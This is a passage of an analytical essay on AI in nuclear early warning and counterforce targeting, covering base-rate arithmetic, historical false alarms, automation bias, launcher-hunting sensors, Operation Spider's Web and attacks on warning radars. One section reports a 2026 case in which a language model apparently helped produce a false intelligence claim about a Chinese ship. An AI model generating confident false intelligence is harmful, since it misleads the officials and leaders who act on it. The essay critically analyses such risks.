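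The deadline exists because an attack could destroy land-based missiles in their silos. An American president could instead wait for the first explosions and retaliate from submarines. A government with few weapons that would survive an attack has less freedom to wait, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

### Where AI comes in

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, notes that highly automated systems already process the infrared and radar data used for early warning. He suggests that AI could combine these data with records of earlier launches and intelligence about the enemy's nuclear readiness and patrols.

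*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes some narrower uses. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest the sensor is broken. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections analysts might miss.

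A more ambitious idea is to predict an attack from preparations, such as crews fuelling missiles or moving mobile launchers out of their bases. This could give hours or days of warning instead of minutes. But armed forces also do these things in exercises, or because they fear being attacked.

The Soviet Union tried something similar in the early 1980s. A declassified 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a KGB computer model that compared Soviet and American strength using some 40,000 weighted items. The KGB also told its officers abroad to look for signs of a coming attack, such as unusual late-night activity in government offices. Officers reported these signs because Moscow had asked for them, without believing that they pointed to an attack, and the reports made Moscow more worried. AI could process far more reports, but it would not correct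 this fault if the people supplying them knew what their superiors expected.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and that sensors detect 99% of attacks but give a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. In 100,000 days, or about 274 years, there would be on average one attack and 100 false alarms. Even with sensors this accurate, only about 1% of alarms would mean an attack.

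This is the base-rate problem: when an event is rare, even a small error rate produces more false alarms than real ones. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *s* the share of attacks that the sensors catch, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. The chance that an alarm is real is then

*ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

| Chance of an attack that day | Chance of a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
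|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

Catching every attack instead of 99% of them would leave the first figure at about 1%, but cutting false alarms a hundredfold would raise it to 50% (second row).

In the third row, the sensors are no better than in the first, but a crisis has made an attack a hundred times as likely. Leaders are right to take an alarm more seriously then, but a crisis is also the worst time for a malfunction, because a false alarm looks the same as it would in peacetime and leaders have more reason to believe it.

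A crisis might also produce more false alarms, particularly from software that detects preparations for an attack, because nervous forces move around more. If false alarms became ten times as common, the chance that any given alarm was real would fall to 9%, as in the fourth row. Leaders who allowed for the greater danger of attack but not for the extra false alarms would be too ready to believe that an attack had begun.

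Long's suggestion of adding intelligence on enemy readiness creates a risk of counting the crisis twice. Software that allows for the crisis might correctly put the chance of an attack at 50%. A president who did not know that the software had already allowed for the crisis might raise the figure again. Multiplying the odds by 100 a second time turns 50% into 99%.

These figures are only illustrations. Nobody can measure *p*, because no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, but there are some records of false alarms. Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart reported in 1980 that over 18 months the American system had produced 147 false alarms serious enough for officers to evaluate them as possible attacks. Another four led commanders to put bomber or missile crews on higher alert. Those four alone amount to one every four or five months, about seven times the rate in the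 example. (The same arithmetic applies to sensors that detect chemical or radiological releases.)

### When two sensors share an error

The United States looks to confirm a warning with two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground-based radars. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, call this rule "dual phenomenology". Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so something that causes a false reading in one should not usually cause one in the other.

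If both sensors have the accuracy assumed above and their errors are independent, they would both give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. In ordinary times, an alarm from both would mean an attack about 91% of the time, compared with 1% for an alarm from one. But a rule requiring both alarms would miss about 2% of attacks instead of 1%.

If one in ten of each sensor's false alarms came from something that affects both, such as a fault in the computer that processes their data, both would give a false alarm together about once in 10,000 days. The chance that an alarm from both sensors is real would then fall from 91% to 9%. If only one in 100 were shared, it would fall to 47%. A third sensor connected to the same computer would hardly help.

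Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should also require agreement between two AI systems that use different algorithms and training data. This would help if the systems made different mistakes. But errors in one satellite's data would affect both programs if they relied on it, and programs trained on similar records might make the same mistakes. AI that merged satellite and radar data before anyone saw them separately could even remove the independence that the present rule relies on, so officers would still need to see each source by itself. They would also lose their independent check if an enemy destroyed the warning radars during a conventional war.

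### The false alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the American bomber and missile force showed a massive Soviet attack. Missile crews went on alert, and fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and concluded within minutes that the attack was not real. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computer. The screens at all the command posts showed the same attack because they were all getting their information from that computer.

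On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more, but Stanislav Petrov dismissed the alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had looked like the heat of rocket engines. Petrov doubted that the United States would attack with so few missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and not very reliable. His reasoning could have failed if the United States had been attempting a small strike on the Soviet leadership, and he later put the odds of a real attack at about even.

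Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations between the superpowers were very bad. Software that took this tension into account would have made an attack seem more likely.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the coast of Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile fired from a submarine. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some specialists on Russian forces doubt that the country came anywhere near launching its own missiles. The rocket was heading away from Russia. The radar had correctly detected a rocket, but its crews didn't know what it was for, because nobody had passed on the letter in which Norway had announced the launch weeks beforehand.

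People resolved all three alarms using information that the machines did not have, but software could have used much of it. A program could check whether the missiles on a screen appear in the raw data from any sensor. It could also allow for the angle of the sun and check a launch against a list of announced launches. Such checks might have ended each alarm sooner or prevented it.

Engineers, however, learned which checks they needed only from these incidents. The three alarms had different causes, and people dealt with them using facts that nobody had thought to give the machines. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since Depp and Scharre wrote that AI often lacks Petrov's grasp of context, and a future system might well flag five missiles as an odd first strike. But participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in February 2026 called AI models "spiky",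 meaning very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, which makes it hard to know in advance whether a model would detect the next unfamiliar fault.

### Trusting the machine too much

An officer who checks warnings is useful only if the officer can disagree with them. Suppose the officer rejects nine out of ten false alarms and accepts all the real ones. In the original example, the chance that an accepted alarm is real then rises from 1% to about 9%. If the officer accepts every alarm, the chance stays at 1%, even though a human is still in the loop.

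Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. People who monitor nuclear warnings, like the Patriot's crews, have long quiet periods and then very little time to respond. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) adds that leaders under stress are vulnerable to this bias, and that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

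The wording of a warning also matters. Depp and Scharre give the example of an algorithm that detects a crew fuelling a missile. If it reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more information, but "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion that the analyst may never question.

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship, CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to generate the report, according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. Mehta (2026) writes in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that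 officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentified cargo to the analyst, so it is unclear how much of the mistake was the model's. Biddle's title also goes too far, since boarding one ship would have been a serious incident but far from war. Because this was an ordinary intelligence report rather than a missile warning, officials had longer than six minutes to find the error. The false claim still reached the planning stage, even though there were people between the model and the operation throughout.

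### Learning from attacks that never happened

Long considers warning a suitable task for AI partly because there are extensive historical data. Such data exist for missile launches, which sensors have recorded in large numbers during tests, space missions and conventional wars, but not for nuclear missile attacks. AI can therefore learn to identify a missile much more easily than it can learn to judge whether the missile is the start of a nuclear war. Agahi makes a similar distinction, noting that the second judgment depends on political and military context.

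Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to making AI safe for nuclear decisions. A program that has learned what submarine patrols look like in peacetime might flag almost everything as unusual in a crisis. Engineers could train it on simulated attacks, but it would learn their assumptions. If every simulated attack involved hundreds of missiles, the program might fail to flag a real attack with five.

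Testing is hard for the same reason. If a system runs for *n* days without a false alarm, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 3/*n* per day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 days, the system would have to run for 300,000 days, or about 820 years, without one. Engineers can replay old recordings much faster than that, but nearly all of those recordings come from peacetime.

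An enemy might also deceive the system. Governments have an obvious reason to hide a real attack but much less reason to fake one, since the victim might retaliate with nuclear weapons. A third party could have more to gain from faking an attack. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) revisits a Cold War worry that a smaller state or another outsider could draw two nuclear powers into war with each other.

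Predicting an attack from signs of preparation seems more vulnerable to deception than detecting a missile in flight. Faking a launch convincingly would be hard, because an infrared satellite would have to detect something very hot climbing through the atmosphere, and a radar would then have to detect an object in the right place. An outsider who hacked the data links could bypass the sensors, as the training data did by accident in 1979. It would probably be easier to plant forged images, documents or ship positions in the material that AI searches for signs of preparation. Researchers have also shown many times that changes to a picture too small for people to notice can make an image classifier mislabel it.

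### The case for better warning

Most published opinion on AI in nuclear systems is negative. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes a chatbot-assisted search that found several hundred works since 2022, predominantly negative about AI in nuclear operations and command. The count left out articles by the US military or about its views, as well as work on arms control. The number of critics is little evidence that they are right, and the argument on the other side is fairly strong.

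The present early-warning system already makes mistakes. Long thinks that the risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with that of the existing semi-automated system. He gives no figures, but his comparison is the right one, because early warning without AI would still depend on older software, not only on officers with Petrov's judgment. According to Agahi, technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms, and software that recognises a faulty sensor would deal with that problem.

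More accurate warnings could make leaders more willing to act on them, which would offset some of the benefit. The number of mistaken launches depends on how many false alarms occur and how often leaders launch in response. If AI cut false alarms a hundredfold, mistaken launches would increase only if leaders became more than a hundred times as likely to launch on each one. For example, a government that would now launch on one false alarm in 10,000 would have to start launching on more than one in 100. That is a considerable safety margin, but it assumes a large reduction in false alarms, which may be hard to achieve.

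AI could also give leaders more time to decide. If it shortened the assessment by two minutes, a president with six minutes to decide would have eight. Warning of preparations for an attack could give leaders much more time, enough to call the other government or move vulnerable forces without firing anything. More reliable sensors could also show leaders that an attack was not happening, which may be just as valuable in a crisis.

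The saved minutes help only if they give the president more time to decide. Armed forces might instead use them to launch faster, or the government might adopt a plan that assumes a quicker decision. Speed was the most consistent worry at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable, which brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research. One panellist said that delay can help de-escalate a conflict, because diplomacy and other human channels slow things down. Participants contrasted this with the Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy, which aims to speed up adoption and treats it as a race.

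Governments could get some of the benefits without AI. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to share warning data at a joint centre in Moscow, but the centre never opened. A reliable exchange of launch notices would have helped in the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident, and AI could automatically check each new launch against those notices.

Governments' expectations about how AI will develop may affect how soon they use it for early warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* examines how beliefs about technological progress affect the risks countries will take with AI in nuclear systems. For instance, a government convinced that its rival was far ahead might install a system before it had finished testing it, even if the rival was having the same problems.

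### The debate from 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, Depp and Scharre argued that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning, provided designers took account of how people behave around machines. They wanted the United States to clarify its policy of keeping a human in the loop, for example by explaining whether a person could simply pass on an algorithm's recommendation to the president or would have to examine the data and reach their own judgement.

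Scharre and Depp (2026) returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. They wrote that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, though work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. The Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for intelligence and planning in its operations in Iran. Scharre and Depp saw modest progress among nuclear powers towards agreeing on human control.

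The two articles differ mainly in emphasis. The first is about what AI might do inside nuclear systems, while the second finds that most of the activity is outside them. This is only partly reassuring, because ordinary intelligence reaches the same leaders who would have to judge a nuclear warning. The false report about the Chinese ship, which became public three months after the review, came from this kind of intelligence work.

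Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, are more pessimistic. They argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war by delivering information faster than people can digest it, even if it never launches a weapon, recommends a strike or makes a mistake. Leaders may also misjudge accurate information. In one example, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official reads more into this than the data justify.

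Their evidence concerns "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults considered a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no further American troop deaths. The strike was preferred to continuing the war by 31.6% of participants when it would kill 100,000 civilians and by 27.6% when it would kill 2 million. The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the deadlier strike fell to 5.1%, but total support for using either one rose to 40%.

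The experiment supports Slovic and Lin's claim that accurate figures are not enough. It also shows how much the presentation of options can matter, which is a problem for anyone designing a screen for a president. Depp and Scharre hope that better interfaces and training will preserve human judgement, whereas Slovic and Lin think that leaders also need institutions to protect them from their worst impulses. The experiment did not involve AI, a false alarm or real leaders, so it does not show that AI makes nuclear war more likely.

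### What the nuclear powers have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain promised that year to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI, and joined the United States and France in a statement on human control of launches. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees this as evidence of a growing international consensus. Russia was not a party to the three-country statement or the agreement between Xi and Biden.

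None of these promises rules out AI in early warning. The American promise comes closest to regulating that use, because a warning plainly informs the president, but Depp and Scharre note that it is unclear how far down the chain of command the promise applies. A government could keep a promise about launch decisions even if AI selected almost everything its leader saw before deciding.

Chatham House proposes extending the human-in-the-loop agreement between China and the United States to all nuclear-armed states, or having leaders make separate declarations. The Arms Control Association considers the principle necessary but insufficient, since governments have no agreed definitions and no way of holding each other to it. It also wants technical safeguards, which fail-safe reviews could test, and wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation so that leaders have less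 reason to act on a warning before checking it. However, the United States and Russia have both kept the option of launching on warning, because their land-based missiles may not survive a real attack if leaders wait for confirmation.

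## Finding and destroying weapons of mass destruction before they are used

A government that fears a nuclear attack can plan to launch on warning, or it can try to destroy the enemy's weapons before they are launched. Striking first because an attack seems imminent is called pre-emption, and it works only if the attacker can find the weapons. Drones, satellites and image-recognition software are making them easier to find. This might allow a government to stop a real attack, but it might also lead an enemy that fears losing its weapons to fire them while it still can.

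### The arithmetic of striking first

Suppose a government believes there is a chance *q* that the enemy is about to attack. Striking first would cost the government *L*₁, mostly because the weapons it missed would hit back. Letting the enemy strike first would cost it *L*₂. If waiting costs nothing when no attack comes, the average cost of waiting is *q* times *L*₂, and striking first looks better when

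*qL*₂ > *L*₁

Suppose *L*₂ is 100 and the government would still lose 20 (*L*₁) if it struck first. Striking then makes sense only if it thinks an attack is more than 20% likely. If better sensors help it destroy more of the enemy's weapons and *L*₁ falls to 5, the threshold falls to 5%, even if the enemy has done nothing different.

*L*₁ has to include every loss from striking first, such as losing allies, being blamed for a nuclear war, and killing enemy civilians, if leaders care about that. Sensors do little to reduce these losses. If they came to 15, the same improvement in sensors would lower the required belief from 35% to 20%, which is less alarming. The formula also treats the decision as now or never, but a government that waits ten minutes may learn that its warning was false.

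### What the hunted side can do

A weaker state that keeps its nuclear missiles on 20 trucks can respond to better sensors by dispersing the trucks, delegating authority to fire the missiles, or planning to use them early.

Dispersing mobile launchers makes them harder to hit, but it looks like preparation for an attack. Russia and China both keep theirs in garrison in peacetime, according to pimpale's blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* Fetter and Sankaran (2024) warn in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that an enemy who can see launchers getting ready to leave may think it has a last chance to destroy them. If dispersal raises the stronger side's estimate of *q* from 3% to 10%, and its *L*₁ is 5, this defensive move makes striking look worthwhile.

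Delegation means that killing the leaders no longer prevents retaliation, but it also gives more people the power to start a nuclear war by mistake. (Handing the decision to a machine is the extreme version.)

Early use is the most worrying response. Defense Priorities, a Washington research group, describes an argument by other analysts that smaller nuclear states have incentives to "go early and go massively" before they lose their weapons. The formula gives some reason to doubt that fear of losing the weapons is enough to make firing them sensible. A small state that fires first at a much stronger one can expect a devastating reply, so its *L*₁ might be 90 against an *L*₂ of 100. It would then have to be 90% sure that an attack was coming for firing first to make sense. Early use becomes more tempting if leaders expect to die anyway, or hope that one or two nuclear explosions will halt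 an invasion.

FPRI (2020), an American foreign-policy institute, expects the hunt for mobile missiles to cause arms races, because a state with more time and money can build more weapons.

Fetter and Sankaran point out that better surveillance can also lower *q* by making surprise less likely. But the same satellites lower *L*₁. If *L*₁ falls from 20 to 5, *q* has to fall by three-quarters to keep the same safety margin.

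### Kill Chain

South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, has announced that it may strike North Korea's before they are used. Its "Kill Chain" plan, which dates from the early 2010s, is to detect signs of an imminent North Korean nuclear or missile attack and destroy the launchers with conventional missiles and aircraft. Two other plans back it up, one for missile defence and one for massive retaliation against the North's leaders. Officials originally described a timetable of about 30 minutes, with one minute to detect a threat, one to identify it, three to decide and 25 to strike.

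That timetable suited an enemy whose crews spent a long time fuelling their missiles in the open. North Korea has since developed solid-fuel missiles, which crews can fire much sooner after leaving cover. To act in time, South Korea would have to rely on earlier and vaguer signs, and many of those also appear before an exercise.

Kill Chain is meant to deter by denial, which means convincing North Korea that an attack would fail. Because of it, the North also knows that its launchers are in danger whenever it appears to be preparing an attack. The 2022 North Korean law that provides for automatic retaliation also permits nuclear use when the leadership judges that an attack on itself or on its nuclear command is imminent. Each government has therefore said that it may strike first if it judges that the other is about to attack, a situation much like that of Schelling's householder and burglar.

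South Korea keeps adding weapons for such a conflict. *South Korea's hypersonic leap runs into North Korea's nuclear wall* (Honrada, 2026) describes the first flight of a South Korean hypersonic glide vehicle as part of an accelerating effort to field counterstrike weapons. *KTSSMing Them Softly* (Eveleth, 2026) reports that South Korea deployed more than 300 short-range missiles in 2024. Eveleth is less alarmed by the number than by their placement in fixed concrete blockhouses, tightly clustered at three sites in the north of the country. Missiles packed together in known places are easy to destroy, so in a crisis South Korea might feel pressure to use them before losing them.

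No crisis has yet tested the plan, so its effect on North Korean decisions is a matter of argument.

### How machines search for launchers

Governments have traditionally protected nuclear weapons by hiding them or by putting them in hardened structures such as concrete silos. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology has weakened both methods, because better sensors make hidden weapons easier to find and more accurate weapons threaten silos.

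The search for a mobile launcher begins with satellites. Satellites with cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, and over land they have both about 30% of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a satellite could have photographed all four at once less than 1% of the time.

Radar works at night and through cloud, and some radars can detect moving vehicles. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost at least $33 billion to design and build and could image a given area only 20% to 40% of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each covers far less ground than a large one would, but Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently. Other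 satellites can locate a launcher or command post by its radio signals.

Drones can carry radars and cameras much closer to the target and stay there for hours. But they can't fly over another country's territory in peacetime without causing an incident, and in wartime air defences may shoot them down.

Gaps in coverage matter because launchers move. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 300 square kilometres ten minutes after a satellite last detected it. After half an hour, the area grows to about 2,800 square kilometres, although roads and terrain rule out much of it.

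AI helps mainly by sorting the images and signals, which are far too numerous for human analysts. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the policy researcher Sam Winter-Levy said that governments could train software on photographs of launchers, many of which appear in public parades. The software could then shrink the area an attacker has to search. It could also shrink the area to bombard, because most unclassified models of such a strike assume that the attacker would use nuclear warheads against every place a launcher might be. The US military has a research programme on using machine learning to anticipate North Korean launches and track the missiles.

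Finding launchers involves the same base-rate problem as early warning, because a country has many more trucks than launchers. According to Fetter and Sankaran, software that mistook just 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies roughly a million other vehicles for each launcher.

Software's estimates of its own accuracy can also be wrong. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost overhead. The program was correct about 25% of the time but estimated its success rate at 90%. Image recognition has improved a great deal since Defense One reported that test in 2021, but an enemy may hide its best camouflage and decoys until a war, in which case engineers could not test the software against them beforehand.

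### Searching the sea

Submarines are harder to find than trucks. Radar does not work underwater, so navies listen for submarines instead. But the sea is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres on the surface, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. One moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable waves.

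Another way to find submarines is to detect how their steel hulls disturb the Earth's magnetic field. Ordinary instruments can do this at a few hundred metres. Fetter and Sankaran suppose that future quantum sensors could do it reliably at five kilometres, which nobody has achieved outside a laboratory. American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean while staying within range of targets in Russia. Scanning that area once a day with such sensors would take about 10,000 aerial drones or 100,000 underwater drones in constant operation. The aerial fleet would be comparable in number to all the commercial aircraft in flight at any moment, and the underwater fleet to all the ships at sea.

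AI could help find submarines by combining weak traces from many sensors, and underwater drones could watch for them in narrow straits. A country whose submarines have to pass through such straits is therefore more exposed than one with open coasts.

### Twenty launchers

If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, it has a 12% chance of destroying them all. At 99% for each, the chance of destroying them all is 82%. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 20, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.7% for each.

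| Number of launchers | Chance of destroying all, at 90% each | At 99% each | At 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |

The table shows why building more launchers is an effective way to counter better sensors, and why a small arsenal is much more vulnerable than a large one.

These figures assume that finding one launcher does not make the attacker more likely to find the others. If the attacker had hacked a command network that reported every launcher's position, it might find all of them or, if the data were false, none. Each launcher could still have a 90% chance of being destroyed, but the chance of destroying all 20 would also be 90%. Spying and hacking could therefore raise the chance of a successful disarming strike more than steady improvements in satellites would.

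Whether an attacker needs to be almost certain of destroying every launcher depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. Suppose each missile that survives and hits back causes the attacker a loss of 5, so that all 20 would cause the loss of 100 in the first example. With an 80% chance of destroying each launcher, four survive on average and *L*₁ is 20. With a 95% chance, one survives on average and *L*₁ is 5. The attacker still has only a 36% chance of destroying all 20, which would deter almost any government that felt safe. But a government that put the chance of being attacked at 10% would lose less on average by striking first. The difficulty of finding every launcher therefore does more to prevent an unprovoked attack than to prevent one by frightened leaders.

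Frightened leaders would be more dangerous if they overestimated how many launchers their software could find. If they believed it could find 90% of the 20 launchers, they would expect two to survive and estimate *L*₁ at 10. If it could actually find only 25%, 15 would survive and *L*₁ would be 75.

Missile defence could stop some of the surviving missiles. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of hitting. If only two missiles survived and the defenders fired four interceptors at each, they would have about a 92% chance of stopping both, provided the interceptors failed independently and decoys did not fool them. If 50 missiles survived, the defenders would run out of interceptors.

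### Operation Spider's Web

Parked aircraft are much easier to find than trucks or submarines. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked four Russian air bases with 117 small drones, launched from cargo trucks parked nearby. Two of the bases were more than 1,000 miles from Ukraine. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* describes how Ukraine's security service smuggled the drones into Russia, hid them in wooden cabins and hired Russian drivers who did not know what they were carrying. The cabin roofs opened by remote control, and the trucks blew up afterwards. Each drone cost $600–1,000, and the planning took more than 18 months.

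Russia had been using bombers from those bases to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. Many of the aircraft there can also carry nuclear weapons, so the operation shows that drones can damage a nuclear force, but Ukraine was not trying to pre-empt a nuclear attack.

Ukrainian officials said the drones had hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13. President Zelensky put the damage at 34% of Russia's cruise-missile bombers. Satellite images and videos available in the first few days showed fewer hits. From these, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* counts at least seven bombers destroyed or damaged at Belaya in Siberia and four at Olenya in the Arctic. It also counts a cargo plane at Olenya, two A-50 radar aircraft at Ivanovo and an unknown number of bombers at Dyagilevo. Later images may have raised the total.

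The 11 bombers were about 9% of the 126 that CSIS lists. Eight of them were Tu-95s, the main aircraft in a strategic nuclear bomber force of about 65. Russia no longer makes the Tu-95, so it can't easily replace them. But bombers carry only 586 of Russia's estimated 2,832 strategic warheads, and the rest are on land-based missiles and submarines. Even if Ukraine had destroyed every bomber, Russia would still have had about four-fifths of its strategic warheads.

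The two CSIS articles disagree about whether AI found and struck the targets. The one with the aircraft count says that drones "independently located and struck targets" using AI that had learned to recognise Russian aircraft. The other says that pilots outside Russia controlled the drones through Russian mobile-phone networks, and that nobody has publicly confirmed any autonomous strikes. It reports that open-source autopilot software kept each drone stable when commands were delayed. Ukrainian planners had also studied the targeted types of aircraft in a museum to find weak points such as fuel tanks, and probably used what they learned to train software that could help a pilot aim. The second account gives much more technical detail and is more convincing. If it is right, the attack is mainly evidence about cheap remotely controlled drones.

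Russia's first public response was muted. A deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, urged the United States and Britain to prevent further escalation, and the foreign ministry accused the West of supporting the attack. Putin told President Trump that he would respond. On the night of 5 June, Russia launched more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukraine and called this retaliation for "terrorist acts". But it had launched 472 drones on the night before Spider's Web, so the retaliation is hard to distinguish from Russia's routine attacks. CSIS found no public sign of a change in Russia's nuclear posture.

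### Attacks on warning radars

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two of the radars that warn Russia of incoming nuclear missiles, at Armavir in the south and near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. Satellite images showed damage at Armavir.

A country that loses a radar still has all its weapons, but it is easier to attack by surprise and has one less way to check whether an alarm is false. The loss might also look like the first step in a nuclear attack, because an attacker would want to blind its victim. Russia could rule out a nuclear strike by Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, but it could not be so sure about Ukraine's nuclear-armed supporters. Ryabkov warned that the response might be "asymmetrical" and that the United States was underestimating how serious it could be.

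Iran has since attacked American warning systems on a larger scale. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reports strikes on radars, satellite communications and aircraft at bases in five Gulf states. *Iran strikes on US Mideast bases first took out early-warning systems* (Reo, 2026), an Associated Press analysis, found that Iran first concentrated on warning systems and aircraft hangars, which cleared the way for attacks on warehouses and troop housing. Radars that defend bases against regional missiles are a natural target in a conventional war, but attacks on warning equipment are more dangerous when it also serves nuclear forces. Fetter and Sankaran give the example of a war over Taiwan, in which China might attack American warning satellites to weaken regional missile defences and the United States might take this as an attempt to blind it before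 a nuclear strike.

### Why Russia did not use nuclear weapons

Russia's published doctrine allows, but does not require, a nuclear response to an attack on critical military sites if their loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation. CSIS thinks Spider's Web met this condition, but that is debatable because Russia could have retaliated with its missiles and submarines as before.

Russia's restraint is probably best explained by the survival of those missiles and submarines. Ukraine could not have followed up with an attack on Russia's remaining weapons, so Russia had no need to use them before losing them. In the formula, the *q* that matters to Russia is the chance of a disarming strike, and losing 11 bombers to a country without nuclear weapons hardly changed it.

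Russia would also have risked a direct war with NATO and the loss of support from China and India if it had used a nuclear weapon, and few targets in Ukraine would have justified those risks.

CSIS offers a third explanation, that Russia's reaction depends on who takes part in an attack. When Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable bombers with its own drones in July and August 2023, Russia issued routine statements. After Ukraine fired Western missiles into Russia in November 2024, Russia launched a new nuclear-capable missile at Ukraine. Russia's sharp reaction to the radar attacks fits this explanation only because Russia blamed the United States for supporting them. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Spider's Web, because Russia alleged Western support then too but did much less in response.

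Using drones may have helped, since the attack killed few people, if any, and did not involve foreign pilots or missiles. But a sabotage team with explosives could have done similar damage and killed as few people, and nobody knows whether Russia would have responded to that differently.

*The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that the operation is most significant because Russia's nuclear threat did not stop it. Deterrence failed in that sense, but Russia's weapons may still deter a nuclear attack or a NATO invasion, where the stakes for Moscow would be much higher.

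One case is also very little evidence of how likely nuclear retaliation is. If an event fails to happen in a single trial, the usual statistical test rules out only probabilities above 95%. Treating the two bomber attacks of 2023, the radar attacks of 2024 and Spider's Web as four separate trials lowers the limit to 53%. Almost everyone believes the risk was lower than that, but they base this on judgments about Russian interests rather than on the record of attacks. The cases are not a random sample either, because Ukraine presumably chose targets that it expected it could hit without serious retaliation.

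### Israel's drones inside Iran

Twelve days after Spider's Web, Israel opened a war with Iran in a similar way. According to CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots*, written while the operation was under way, Israeli commandos had reportedly hidden small explosive drones in Iran months earlier. Just after midnight on 13 June 2025, the drones struck air-defence radars and communications. Minutes later, more than 200 crewed aircraft attacked over 100 nuclear and military targets and killed senior commanders.

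Israel's attack on Iran was preventive, meaning that it aimed to stop a danger from developing later, although Israel called it pre-emptive. It was preventive because Iran was still at least six months from assembling its first nuclear warhead, according to Western estimates cited in Ynetnews' *Beyond interception*. Israel had also attacked preventively in Syria in 2007, when it bombed an unfinished reactor after hacking the Syrian air defences. Prevention avoids the risk of nuclear retaliation because the target has no nuclear weapons yet.

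CSIS credits the combined attack with limiting Iran's first response to about 100 drones. The effect did not last, and a week into the war Ynetnews considered Iran's ballistic missiles the most immediate and deadly threat to Israel.

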